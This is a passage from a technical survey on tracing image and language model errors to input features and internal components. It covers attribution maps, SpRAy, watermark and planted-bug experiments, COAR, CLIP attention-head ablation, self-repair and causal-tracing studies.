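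Large groups reduce this problem. The figures for purses without a buckle imply a group of roughly 600 images, and an 11-point rise in error is very unlikely to be luck in a group of that size. Singla and colleagues got groups this large by analysing ImageNet's training images, about 1,300 per class, because the validation set has only 50 per class. However, errors on training images may differ from errors on new ones. On Waterbirds, for example, analysing the training images would have hidden the failing group.

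Other methods try to filter out the noise. CB-SLICE ranks slices higher when their members share the same wrong answer and have similar concept scores, and lower when the slices are very small. *GH-ESD* (2025), which covers tasks such as locating objects in images, scores how strongly each case shows a described property instead of sorting cases into members and non-members. It accepts the slice only if errors become more common as the property gets stronger. For example, if fog causes a detector to miss pedestrians, the detector should miss more of them in thick fog than in thin fog.

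Statistical tests can mislead in the opposite direction. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) tests whether performance has dropped a lot in any subgroup, and then whether a shift in a few features would explain the drop. The procedure flags those features as potentially important when the data fail to rule out that explanation. A small sample rules out very little, so a long list of flagged features may only mean that the engineer needs more data.

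A list of captions always has a best match, even when none of the captions is right. Jain and colleagues partly address this problem for slices that nobody had planted, such as white cats on grass. They confirmed that the classifier did worse on the test images closest to each "hard" caption than on images close to the "easy" captions. This shows that the weak spot is real, but the test uses CLIP both to choose the caption and to select the images that fit it. Someone could check whether the grass matters by collecting new photographs of white cats on grass and of white cats elsewhere.

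## Tracing errors to parts of the input

After finding a slice of failing inputs, an engineer needs to know which parts of those inputs the model responds to. For images, the usual tool is an *attribution map*, a heatmap of how much each pixel contributed to the output. For example, if a dog classifier fails on dogs without collars, and its maps highlight the necks of dogs with collars, the engineer has good reason to suspect that the classifier relies on the collar.

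### Computing a map

The simplest attribution for a pixel is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when that pixel changes slightly. But the gradient can be zero for a feature that strongly affects the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with a single input that computes *f(x)* = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*). Its output rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, even though changing *x* to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

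Their method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a neutral *baseline* input *x′*, such as a black image, changes it gradually into the real input *x*, and accumulates the gradients along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the attributions for all pixels add up to *F(x)* − *F(x′)*. Computing them takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations per image. The choice of baseline matters because a pixel with the same value in the baseline and the input gets an attribution of zero, regardless of how the model uses it.

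Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) instead takes the output score and passes it back through the network, one layer at a time. If neuron *j* has relevance *R<sub>j</sub>*, the neurons that feed into it share that relevance in proportion to what they contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

Here *z<sub>ij</sub>* is the contribution of neuron *i* to neuron *j*, usually neuron *i*'s activation times the connecting weight. For example, if a neuron has relevance 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, the inputs receive relevance 4 and 2. The process continues down to the pixels, whose scores add up to the original output.

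LRP has several variants. LRP-ε adds a small number to the denominator to keep it from getting too close to zero. LRP-αβ treats positive and negative contributions separately. Suppose a neuron has relevance 2 and its inputs contributed 3 and −1. The basic rule gives them 3 and −1, while LRP-αβ with common settings gives them 4 and −2. Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can produce different maps for two networks that give identical outputs on every input. They argued from axioms because they could not think of an experiment that would distinguish a faulty map from the effects of a misbehaving model or an unnatural test image.

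### The copyright tag

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) used LRP to compare a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that computes statistics of small image patches and takes a weighted sum of them. Both classified images from PASCAL VOC 2007, a popular benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 categories. They were about equally good at finding horses. Average precision, which measures how well a model ranks horse images above others, was 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

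The network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's maps highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag. Nobody had noticed these tags in almost a decade of using the benchmark.

When the researchers cut the tag out of a photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, but the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled the car a horse. It also recognised boats mainly by the water beneath them, and it labelled a shipwreck on dry land an aeroplane.

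### Sorting maps with SpRAy

Looking through maps one at a time is slow and makes uncommon shortcuts easy to miss. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups the maps before anyone looks at them. SpRAy computes an LRP map for every image in a class, shrinks the maps to a common size, and links each map to the ones most similar to it. It then uses spectral clustering to find groups with many links within them and few between them.

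SpRAy estimates the number of groups from the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the links between maps. If the maps formed four completely separate groups, exactly four eigenvalues would be zero. If the groups are nearly separate, four eigenvalues are close to zero and the fifth is noticeably larger. SpRAy looks for this jump, called an *eigengap*, and a person then examines maps from each group.

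SpRAy found four strategies that the Fisher vector classifier used to recognise horses. One used the horse and rider, another used hurdles and other riding equipment, and the other two used the copyright tag, one in portrait photographs and one in landscape photographs. The last two are the same shortcut, which SpRAy separated because the tag appears in a different place, so people still need to interpret the groups.

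SpRAy also exposed a shortcut in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they inspected maps for all 20 categories by hand. The network accepts only square images, so the software padded the others by repeating their border pixels. In photographs of aeroplanes this padding was usually plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding strongly affected the output.

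*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extends SpRAy by plotting its clustering results in two dimensions so that people can explore them visually. The clusters can also serve as labels for retraining, although any clustering errors then become labeling errors.

### Shortcuts in models trained without labels

Many classifiers are built on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model usually trained without labels for the classifier's task. A shortcut in the foundation model can affect every classifier that uses it. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) looked for such shortcuts. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*.

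These models have no class score to trace back, so the researchers traced similarity instead. A foundation model turns two images into vectors Φ(*x*) and Φ(*x′*), whose dot product measures how similar the images are to the model. A method called BiLRP divides this number among pairs of regions, one from each image:

$$\mathrm{BiLRP} = \sum_k \mathrm{LRP}\big(\Phi_k(x)\big)\otimes \mathrm{LRP}\big(\Phi_k(x')\big)$$

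Φ<sub>k</sub> is the *k*-th number in the vector, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one map by every entry of the other.

In PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images, the similarity between example X-rays of COVID-19 patients came from text printed on both images. A COVID-19 classifier built on this model had an accuracy of 88.6%, averaged over the two classes. But on images from the more varied of its two sources, it raised false alarms on 40% of the negative cases. (There were only 25 such cases, so this means 10 false alarms.)

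The researchers then compared CLIP with two other foundation models, SimCLR and BarlowTwins, which learn by matching altered copies of the same image. They computed maps for a pair of garbage truck photographs, each with a logo in the corner. They also measured how well a classifier built on each model distinguished eight kinds of truck before and after adding a logo to every image.

| Foundation model | What the maps highlighted | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy with a logo on every image |
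|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | The logo | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| SimCLR | The truck | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| BarlowTwins | The truck | 80.2% | 80.2% |

Here the maps correctly indicated which model the logos would harm.

A map can also miss a problem because it divides the input into the wrong units. Kauffmann and colleagues studied a detector of manufacturing defects that compares each photograph, pixel by pixel, with photographs of intact products. Its maps mostly highlighted the defects, with some unexplained relevance in the background. The researchers then divided the relevance by spatial frequency (how finely the brightness varies) as well as by pixel, and found that most of the background relevance came from very fine detail.

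This suggested that the detector would be sensitive to how the software shrinks its photographs. When the researchers switched to a better resizing method, which smooths out fine detail, the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%, and its F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.80. Adding a blur at the input, so that the detector never received the fine detail, raised the score after the switch to 0.93.

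### The watermark experiment

In these studies, researchers found a suspicious feature in the maps and then showed that the model used it. They did not check whether the maps would have highlighted the same feature in a model that did not use it. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) ran that comparison in *Feature salience*.

They took 4,800 photographs each of cats and dogs and made three versions of the data. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped distinguish the two. In the second, it appeared on half of each, and in the third, it did not appear at all. They trained 25 networks on each version and tested them on all three. The table gives the average AUC.

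| Training data | Tested with watermark linked to class | Tested with watermark on half of each class | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark linked to class | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Watermark on half of each class | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| No watermarks | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The networks in the first row learned the shortcut, since their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the link disappeared. If maps show what a model has learned, the watermark should stand out much more in the maps for these networks than in those for the others.

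Clark and colleagues computed attribution maps with five methods. Their score is the average attribution of the watermark's pixels divided by the average for the whole image. The scores below are for cat photographs with the watermark added.

| Method | Trained with linked watermark | Trained with watermark on half of each class | Trained without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
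| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |

The maps highlighted the watermark in every case, and most strongly for networks that had never seen one in training. A simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't involve a model, scored 1.79. The scores were consistently a little higher for networks that had learned the shortcut than for those trained with the watermark on half of each class, but this difference accounted for only 2% to 3% of the variation in scores. An engineer with one model and nothing to compare it with could not use so small a difference.

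The researchers also retrained the networks with the colour encoding reversed, so that dark pixels had high values and bright ones low values. The networks relied on the watermark about as much as before, with AUC falling from 0.922 to 0.782. But with Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, adding the watermark now lowered the attribution of the area it covered. Integrated Gradients behaved similarly for networks trained with watermarks, and its formula suggests one reason. With a baseline of all zeros, the method multiplies each pixel's accumulated gradient by the pixel's value, so the encoding affects the map even when the picture and the model's performance stay the same.

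This weakens the copyright-tag result as evidence that maps can reveal shortcuts. The tag, like the watermark, is conspicuous text on a photograph, so LRP might well have highlighted it even if the classifier had ignored it. The conclusion that the classifier used the tag is still sound, because it is also supported by experiments that cut the tag out and pasted it onto an image of a car.

But conspicuousness cannot be the whole explanation. LRP did not highlight the copyright tag for the neural network in the horse study, and BiLRP highlighted the truck logo for CLIP but not for SimCLR or BarlowTwins. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the watermark experiment because they involve only a few example images and the two horse classifiers needed different versions of LRP. But in the watermark experiment, Clark and colleagues used only one standard type of network, with default settings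 for each method. They also ignored the sign of the attributions, so their score does not distinguish evidence for "dog" from evidence for "cat".

The maps for networks trained without watermarks may have been partly right. When the researchers added watermarks to half of the test images, the AUC of these networks fell from 0.898 to 0.871, so the watermarks did affect their output. An engineer who took the maps as a sign of a learned shortcut would still be wrong, and would search the training data for watermarks it didn't contain.

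### Planted bugs and unsuspecting users

Earlier tests had given reasons for caution. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted four kinds of bug in image classifiers and checked whether maps would reveal them.

For the first bug, they put every bird in the training data on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest. The resulting model could tell the two backgrounds apart with 97% accuracy without an animal in the picture, and most of the methods they tested highlighted the background. The maps were much less useful for the other bugs. When the researchers mislabeled 10% of the training images, the maps for those images looked much like the maps from a correctly trained model. Some methods, including certain versions of LRP, gave nearly the same map after the researchers randomized the weights in the network's upper layers. Maps for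 images unlike the training data could also look normal.

The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw images, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. The table shows median ratings. (SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image.)

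| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bug | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Background shortcut | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong training labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants clearly rejected the model trained on wrong labels, but mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. They were less sure about the model with the background shortcut. Most said the maps did not highlight what they expected, yet some recommended the model anyway.

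The researchers in that study knew what they had planted and where to look, but an engineer with a new model usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this harder case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in one class of each dataset. They tested attribution maps; TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user names; and a method that finds the training images that most influenced a prediction.

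Maps could reveal the tag and the stripes, but only if someone looked at an image that contained them. Even then, they did not reliably reveal the blur. Maps also highlighted the tag when the model did not rely on it. The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that highlights only the tag, using a similarity score on which 1 is a perfect match. For gradient maps of dog photographs, the score was 0.71 when the model relied on the tag and 0.76 when it did not. For hand X-rays, the scores were 0.65 and 0.56. These results agree with the watermark experiment, which used different data and a different measure.

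The 2022 paper also reports a study of 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. The researchers warned some of them about possible spurious features and told the others nothing. The median ratings, on the same scale as before, were:

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
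| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

People who saw SmoothGrad maps rated the flawed model one point lower than the sound one, whether or not they had been warned, so the maps may have made them slightly more suspicious. But only people who had been warned and also saw results from TCAV, which tested for the planted feature by name, rejected the flawed model.

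*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies directly to this work by proposing a way to compare how well all types of explanation reveal unknown spurious features. It concludes that some may be effective. Even so, these methods only work sometimes and can raise a false alarm over any conspicuous object, so they are better suited to suggesting a shortcut than to proving one.

### Checking a map by editing the input

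An engineer can test a hypothesis drawn from a map by changing the suspected feature in the input and measuring how the output changes. Adebayo and colleagues used such a test to establish which of their own models relied on a planted feature. They took images that lacked the feature and that the model had not assigned to the associated class, added the feature, and counted how many the model then assigned to that class. They treated a model as relying on the feature if more than 85% switched, and as sound if fewer than 10% did.

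The three test sets in the watermark experiment contain the same photographs, so maps and edits can be compared directly. The table below compares the LRP-ε scores with the AUC each group of networks lost when the researchers added watermarks to a random half of each class.

| Training data | Attribution of the watermark (LRP-ε) | AUC lost when watermarks are added |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark linked to class | 1.97 | 0.073 |
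| Watermark on half of each class | 1.76 | 0.007 |
| No watermarks | 2.32 | 0.027 |

The maps make the networks trained without watermarks look the most suspicious, but the edit correctly identifies the networks that learned the shortcut. The edit still needs a control, because an unfamiliar mark somewhat worsened the performance of networks that had never learned anything about it. Sundararajan and colleagues warned in 2017 that a score may drop simply because the network has never seen anything like the edited image.

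In an invented example of such a check, a pneumonia classifier at a new hospital has raised 80 false alarms on X-rays with a letter marker in the corner, and the maps highlight the marker. An engineer paints over the marker and counts how many answers change, then does the same for an equally large patch elsewhere in the original images as a control. Next, the engineer pastes the marker onto X-rays without it, using a scrambled version of the marker as the control.

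| X-rays | Edit | Answers that changed | Answers that changed with the control edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 false alarms | Marker removed | 50 | 6 |
| 200 that the model called clear | Marker added | 58 | 8 |
| 120 correctly detected pneumonia cases | Marker removed | 33 | 3 |

Some answers change after any edit because they were close to the threshold. After subtracting these, the engineer can attribute about 44 of the 80 false alarms to the marker and has to look for another cause of the remaining 36. Adding the marker changed the model's answer to "pneumonia" on 29% of the clear X-rays, compared with 4% for the scrambled version, so the marker's shape matters, not just the presence of something bright in the corner. The 29% is well below the 85% that Adebayo and colleagues required of their planted shortcuts, so the model relies on the marker only partly. The last row shows that about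 30 of the 120 correct detections also depended on the marker, so a repair that merely stopped the model from using it would make it miss a quarter of the pneumonia cases it now finds.

The engineer should also count how often the marker appears with each diagnosis in the training data. If it is equally common with and without pneumonia, the model probably didn't learn it as a shortcut, and may be reacting to something unfamiliar when the image is edited.

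Edits work best for features that are easy to add and remove, such as a tag in an image or a phrase in a language model's prompt. They can miss a shortcut whose clues are spread across the image. In the pneumonia study, for example, almost any region of an NIH X-ray was enough on its own to identify the hospital, so painting over the metal token in the corner would have barely changed the prediction, even if the classifier relied heavily on the hospital's identity.

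## Tracing errors to components inside the model

Clues scattered across an image are hard to edit out, but a few components inside the network may gather them and feed them into its answer. An engineer who finds these components can test them directly and may be able to switch them off.

### Three ways to measure a component's effect

The simplest test is to ablate a component, which means replacing its output, and see whether the wrong answer changes. The result depends on the replacement. Later layers may never have received an output of zero during training, so using zero can change the answer merely because their input is unusual. Using the component's average output disturbs them less. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) instead used the component's output from a different prompt. Single replacements gave noisy results, so they averaged over 15 of them.

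*Activation patching* uses two runs of the model, one that succeeded and one that failed. The engineer copies a component's activation from the successful run into the failed one, lets the rest of the network compute as usual, and checks how much this restores the right answer. On Waterbirds, for example, the two runs could use the same bird on different backgrounds.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, describe a version for language models, causal tracing, which locates the activations that carry a fact. Given the words "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model assigned "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Random noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle" lowered this to 0.001. The experimenter then restores the original activation *v* at one word and one layer, and measures

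$$\text{effect} = p(\text{Seattle}\mid\text{noise}, v\text{ restored}) - p(\text{Seattle}\mid\text{noise})$$

A large effect means *v* carries enough information to recover the answer. Experimenters usually restore several neighbouring layers together. Each test takes a separate run of the model, so for large models researchers often use gradients to estimate the effects of all components at once.

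Both tests usually examine one component or one small block at a time, so they can miss components that matter only in combination. A third approach ablates many random sets of components and fits a simple formula to the results.

### COAR

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, took this third approach with COAR (component attribution via regression). For classifiers, COAR predicts the *margin*, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The model is right when the margin is positive. If *C′* is the set of ablated components, COAR approximates the margin on an example *z* as

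$$f(z, C') \approx b^{(z)} + \sum_{i\notin C'} w_i^{(z)}$$

Here *b* is a constant and *w<sub>i</sub>* is what component *i* adds to the margin while it is switched on. Every example has its own constant and weights. If *b* = 0.5 and three components have weights 1.5, −3 and 0.4, the intact network has a margin of −0.6 and gives a wrong answer. Without the second component, the predicted margin is 2.4, so ablating it should correct the error.

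Shah and colleagues applied this to ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, treating its 22,720 convolution filters as the components. For each image, they set a random 5% of the filters to zero, ran the network and recorded the margin. After 100,000 such runs, they used ordinary linear regression, with one yes-or-no variable per filter, to find the constant and weights that minimised the squared difference between predicted and recorded margins.

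The parts of a network interact, so the formula, which treats them as independent, might have failed badly. To test it, the researchers ablated new random sets of filters and compared the predicted margins with the real ones. The average correlation was 0.65 for ResNet-50, which leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. The best alternative, ablating filters one at a time and adding up their effects, gave 0.34. On a smaller network the correlation was 0.74, and it fell to 0.68 when the researchers ablated 15% of the filters instead of the 10% used for fitting.

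COAR's main drawback is that it takes too much computation to examine every error of a large model. The small network, with 2,306 filters, took 50,000 runs per image, and a vision transformer with 82,944 components took 200,000. COAR still beat the alternatives with two to five times fewer runs, and it doesn't need gradients.

### Repairing a model with COAR

COAR's weights suggest which components to switch off. Let *T* be a set of examples that the model should handle better and *R* a set of reference examples that should stay as they are. For each component, Shah and colleagues compare its average weight μ in the two sets using a t-test:

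$$\tau_i = \frac{\mu_i(T)-\mu_i(R)}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2(T)/|T| + \sigma_i^2(R)/|R|}}$$

The denominator includes σ², the variance of the weights, so the score is closer to zero when a component's weights vary a lot between examples. A very negative τ means that the component lowers the margin much more on the failing examples than on the others. The engineer ablates the *k* components with the most negative scores and can choose *k* by cross-validation.

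| Problem | Components ablated | Accuracy on the failing inputs | Cost elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst group in Waterbirds | 210 of 22,720 | 64% → 83% | None on average accuracy |
| Worst group in CelebA (photographs of celebrities) | 26 of 22,720 | 47% → 85% | Test accuracy fell by 5% |
| Blue square planted in training images of aeroplanes | 25 of 2,306 | 37% → 84% | At most 1% |
| Misleading text added to images, CLIP | 300 (0.4%) | 51% → 89% | None on images without text |

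These edits needed few examples: 20 training images from each group for Waterbirds and CelebA, ten pairs of images for the blue square, and 15 pairs for the misleading text. The researchers found the CLIP edit using text they had added digitally, but it also raised accuracy from 54% to 86% on photographs of objects with real written labels. In every case, however, someone already knew which group was failing or which feature was misleading. Shah and colleagues say that ablation is probably not the best way to edit a model, and that they chose it to test whether the attributions were useful.

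They also corrected single errors. ResNet-50 had labelled a ballpoint pen as a keyboard, and ablating three filters fixed this. They then made a separate edit for each image in ImageNet's validation set that the network misclassified. All of these edits worked, with a median loss of at most 0.2% in overall accuracy. The validation set has 50,000 images, so a 0.2% loss is about 100 images, which is too many to lose for one corrected label. A single-error edit is more useful as a diagnosis, because the other images it affects most are likely to depend on the same filters. For the ballpoint pen, these were mainly pictures of pen-like objects.

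### Splitting CLIP's answer among its attention heads

In some networks, the output is already a sum, so part of the attribution requires no regression. One such network is CLIP, the model that relied on logos in the garbage truck photographs. It classifies an image by comparing the image's vector with the vectors for sentences such as "An image of a waterbird", and it needs no training on the task.

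Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, studied versions of CLIP that process images with a transformer. This kind of network divides the image into patches. In each layer, several attention heads collect information from the patches, and an MLP block (a small network) processes the result. Every head and every block adds its output to a running total, so the final image vector is

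$$M(I) = c_0 + \sum_{l,h} c_{l,h} + \sum_l m_l$$

where *c*<sub>0</sub> is the starting vector, *c<sub>l,h</sub>* is the contribution of head *h* in layer *l*, and *m<sub>l</sub>* is that of the layer's MLP block. If *t* is the vector for a sentence, the dot product *M(I)·t* splits in the same way, and *c<sub>l,h</sub>·t* measures how much one head moved the image towards that sentence. This covers only a head's *direct* contribution. A head also influences later layers, and the sum credits that influence to them.

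Most of the direct contributions had little effect on accuracy. Replacing those of all the MLP blocks with their averages lowered the large CLIP model's ImageNet accuracy only from 75.3% to 74.1%. Doing the same for all attention layers except the last four also made little difference, which left 64 heads to interpret.

To label a head, Gandelsman and colleagues collected 3,498 short image descriptions from ChatGPT and converted them to vectors with CLIP. Their TextSpan algorithm selects the description whose vector accounts for the most variation in the head's output across images. It then removes that vector's direction from the head's outputs and from the remaining descriptions, and repeats. One head's top descriptions were "Urban park greenery", "Cozy home interior" and "Urban subway station", so the researchers labelled it a location head. Other heads specialised in colours, shapes or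 counting. Many had no clear role, such as one whose top five descriptions included a grainy film effect, a beach sunset and the number 10.

The researchers then replaced the direct contributions of all location heads with their averages and tested three sizes of CLIP on Waterbirds. The table gives accuracy before and after.

| Bird and background | Base | Large | Huge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 86.1% → 80.5% | 93.1% → 92.1% | 69.8% → 62.3% |
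| Waterbird on land | 63.5% → 81.6% | 66.2% → 77.8% | 37.2% → 43.3% |
| Landbird on water | 45.6% → 57.5% | 47.7% → 72.9% | 71.0% → 87.9% |
| Landbird on land | 96.1% → 94.3% | 94.8% → 94.9% | 96.4% → 98.0% |

The result is clearest in the large model. Before the ablation, its accuracy on landbirds was 47 points higher on land backgrounds than on water, and the ablation reduced that difference to 22 points. For waterbirds, the corresponding difference fell from 27 points to 14. The background therefore mattered about half as much, with almost no loss of accuracy. In the huge model, nearly all of the improvement was on landbirds. Its accuracy on waterbirds fell about as much on water as it rose on land, so the ablation partly made the model answer "landbird" more often. The model still misclassified most waterbirds on land.

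### Separating bird heads from background heads

A person still has to decide what each head does from TextSpan's descriptions, and people may disagree. *Debiasing CLIP* (Yeo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) replaces this judgment with a comparison between images the model gets wrong and images it gets right, using only images in which the bird and the background suggest different answers. When the model gets such an image wrong, the heads that respond to the background have probably outweighed those that respond to the bird. When it gets one right, the reverse is probably true.

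Locate-Then-Correct scores each attention head by how much its direct contribution favours one class over the other, and keeps only the top head for each image. It labels a head a background head if it ranks first more often among wrong answers than among right ones, and a class head if the reverse is true. The method then replaces the background heads' contributions with their averages. To strengthen the class heads, it uses GPT-4o to list visual differences between waterbirds and landbirds, uses CLIP to turn each difference into a direction, and doubles the part of the head's output that lies along that direction.

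The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

| Treatment | Base | Large | Huge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7% | 44.5% | 50.3% |
| Ablate location heads labelled with TextSpan | 62.3% | 61.8% | 58.7% |
| Ablate background heads only | 62.5% | 51.8% | 60.5% |
| Strengthen class heads only | 67.3% | 72.9% | 69.7% |
| Both steps | 73.3% | 74.6% | 71.3% |
| Both steps, on random heads | 36.9% | 15.2% | 43.1% |

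The full method clearly beats ablating the hand-labelled heads, but most of its advantage comes from strengthening the class heads. Ablation alone did about as well as the hand-labelled version on two models and ten points worse on the large one. (Gandelsman and colleagues reported 72.9% for the large model with their own choice of heads, against 61.8% here. Differences in how people label heads may be part of the reason.)

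Restricting the comparison to conflicting images also matters. When Yeo and colleagues used all images instead, the base model's worst-group accuracy was 15%, because the method misclassified background heads as class heads and strengthened them.

Their "background heads" may not represent the background itself. When the researchers asked CLIP to name the background instead of the bird, ablating these heads did much less damage than ablating a different set. They conclude that these heads mostly *link* backgrounds to kinds of bird. This is an advantage for a repair, since the model can still recognise water after these heads are ablated.

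Results were weaker on CounterAnimal, a collection of more natural photographs that shows animals in usual and unusual surroundings and has many classes instead of two. When Yeo and colleagues reused the background heads they had found on Waterbirds, accuracy on the unusual photographs rose by only 0.2 to 1.1 points. Ablating the heads labelled with TextSpan lowered accuracy on those photographs by 1.3 to 3.6 points. The large gains on Waterbirds are therefore weak evidence of how much an engineer would gain on real photographs.

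### Other components can compensate

Ablation can also miss an important component. McGrath and colleagues studied a language model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The *direct effect* is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's top answer. The *total effect* is how much that score changes when they ablate the layer and let the rest of the network respond.

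Ablating most layers lowered the score of the most likely word by less than the layer's direct effect, even though ablation also deprives later layers of input and so should lower the score by at least as much. Ablating one attention layer often made a later one contribute more. Some late MLP blocks, which normally lower the score, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score, so a layer that adds 3 points would appear to add only 0.9.

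Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary text and found that models from several families compensated for the loss. The amount of compensation varied greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect. One cause is that the model divides the running total of its components' outputs by a measure of that total's size before producing its answer. Removing one head's contribution can make the total smaller, so the remaining contributions are larger after the division.

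This makes a small ablation effect weaker evidence that a component is unimportant. It does not cast the same doubt on a repair that works, because testing the whole model after the ablation already accounts for any compensation. The CLIP experiments avoid the problem by changing the heads' contributions only in the final sum, where no later layer could respond. COAR partly avoids it because it ablates many components at once, so some runs remove a component together with its backup. But its formula only adds weights, so it cannot represent a component that matters only when another is missing.

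### Locating a fact and editing it

Hase and colleagues raised a different objection. Earlier researchers had used causal tracing to choose which layers of a language model to edit to change a fact. Hase's team tested whether edits work better at the layers where tracing locates the fact.

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" tested whether causal tracing, which estimates how much each layer contributes to recalling a fact, shows which layer to edit to change that fact. The study took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly, and replaced each with a false one using ROME, a method that edits the weights of a single MLP block. It ran the edit separately at several layers for each fact and scored how much the edit raised the probability of the new answer. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing result for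 that fact and layer raised this to 94.8%. At the layer that ROME normally edits, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to change (a correlation of −0.13).

Hase and colleagues found that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer they tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the result also held for other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, where tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model carries in others.

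These results suggest that a successful edit doesn't prove the location was right, since the same edit might have worked almost anywhere. They don't show that causal tracing is wrong about where a model carries a fact, and Hase and colleagues say that it answers a different question from the one an editor asks. They worked with short factual prompts and two fairly small models, and advise caution in applying their conclusions elsewhere.

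Shah and colleagues reply directly to this work, describing the value of localisation for editing as contested and presenting their five kinds of edit as evidence that it can help. Their results do not really conflict with those of Hase and colleagues, because COAR uses ablation both to find components and to repair the model. Causal tracing restores an activation, whereas ROME rewrites weights, so there was less reason to expect the two to agree. An engineer should therefore locate a fault using the same kind of change that will later repair it. Even so, the COAR edits do not show that the chosen components were the only or best ones to change.

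### Components that every task needs

A component can be essential for a failing task only because the model needs it for every task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) measures how common this is using *circuits*, small sets of components that together produce a behaviour. It extracts circuits for six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions, from five language models with about 2 to 4 billion parameters each.

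They scored all components on each of 1,000 examples per task, using a fast approximation of activation patching, and kept the top 10% for each example. A task's circuit is the set of components that were in the top 10% for at least half of the examples. They did this once with attention heads and MLP blocks as the components and once with individual neurons. They used two scoring methods: EAP-IG, which applies Integrated Gradients inside the network, and RelP, which uses rules from LRP.

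*Consistency* is the share of components on an example's own list that also belong to the task's circuit; the table reports the median over models and tasks. *Specificity* is the drop in a task's accuracy, in percentage points, from ablating its own circuit minus the drop from ablating another task's circuit.

| Components | Consistency, EAP-IG | Consistency, RelP | Specificity, EAP-IG | Specificity, RelP |
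|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 78.4% | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks were stable from one example to the next, but ablating a different task's circuit hurt performance on a task almost as much as ablating its own. In one model, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. Circuits of neurons were much more specific to their task, but the neurons involved differed greatly between examples of the same task. Features from sparse autoencoders behaved much like neurons in the one model where Li and Subramani tested them. A later section covers removing such features.

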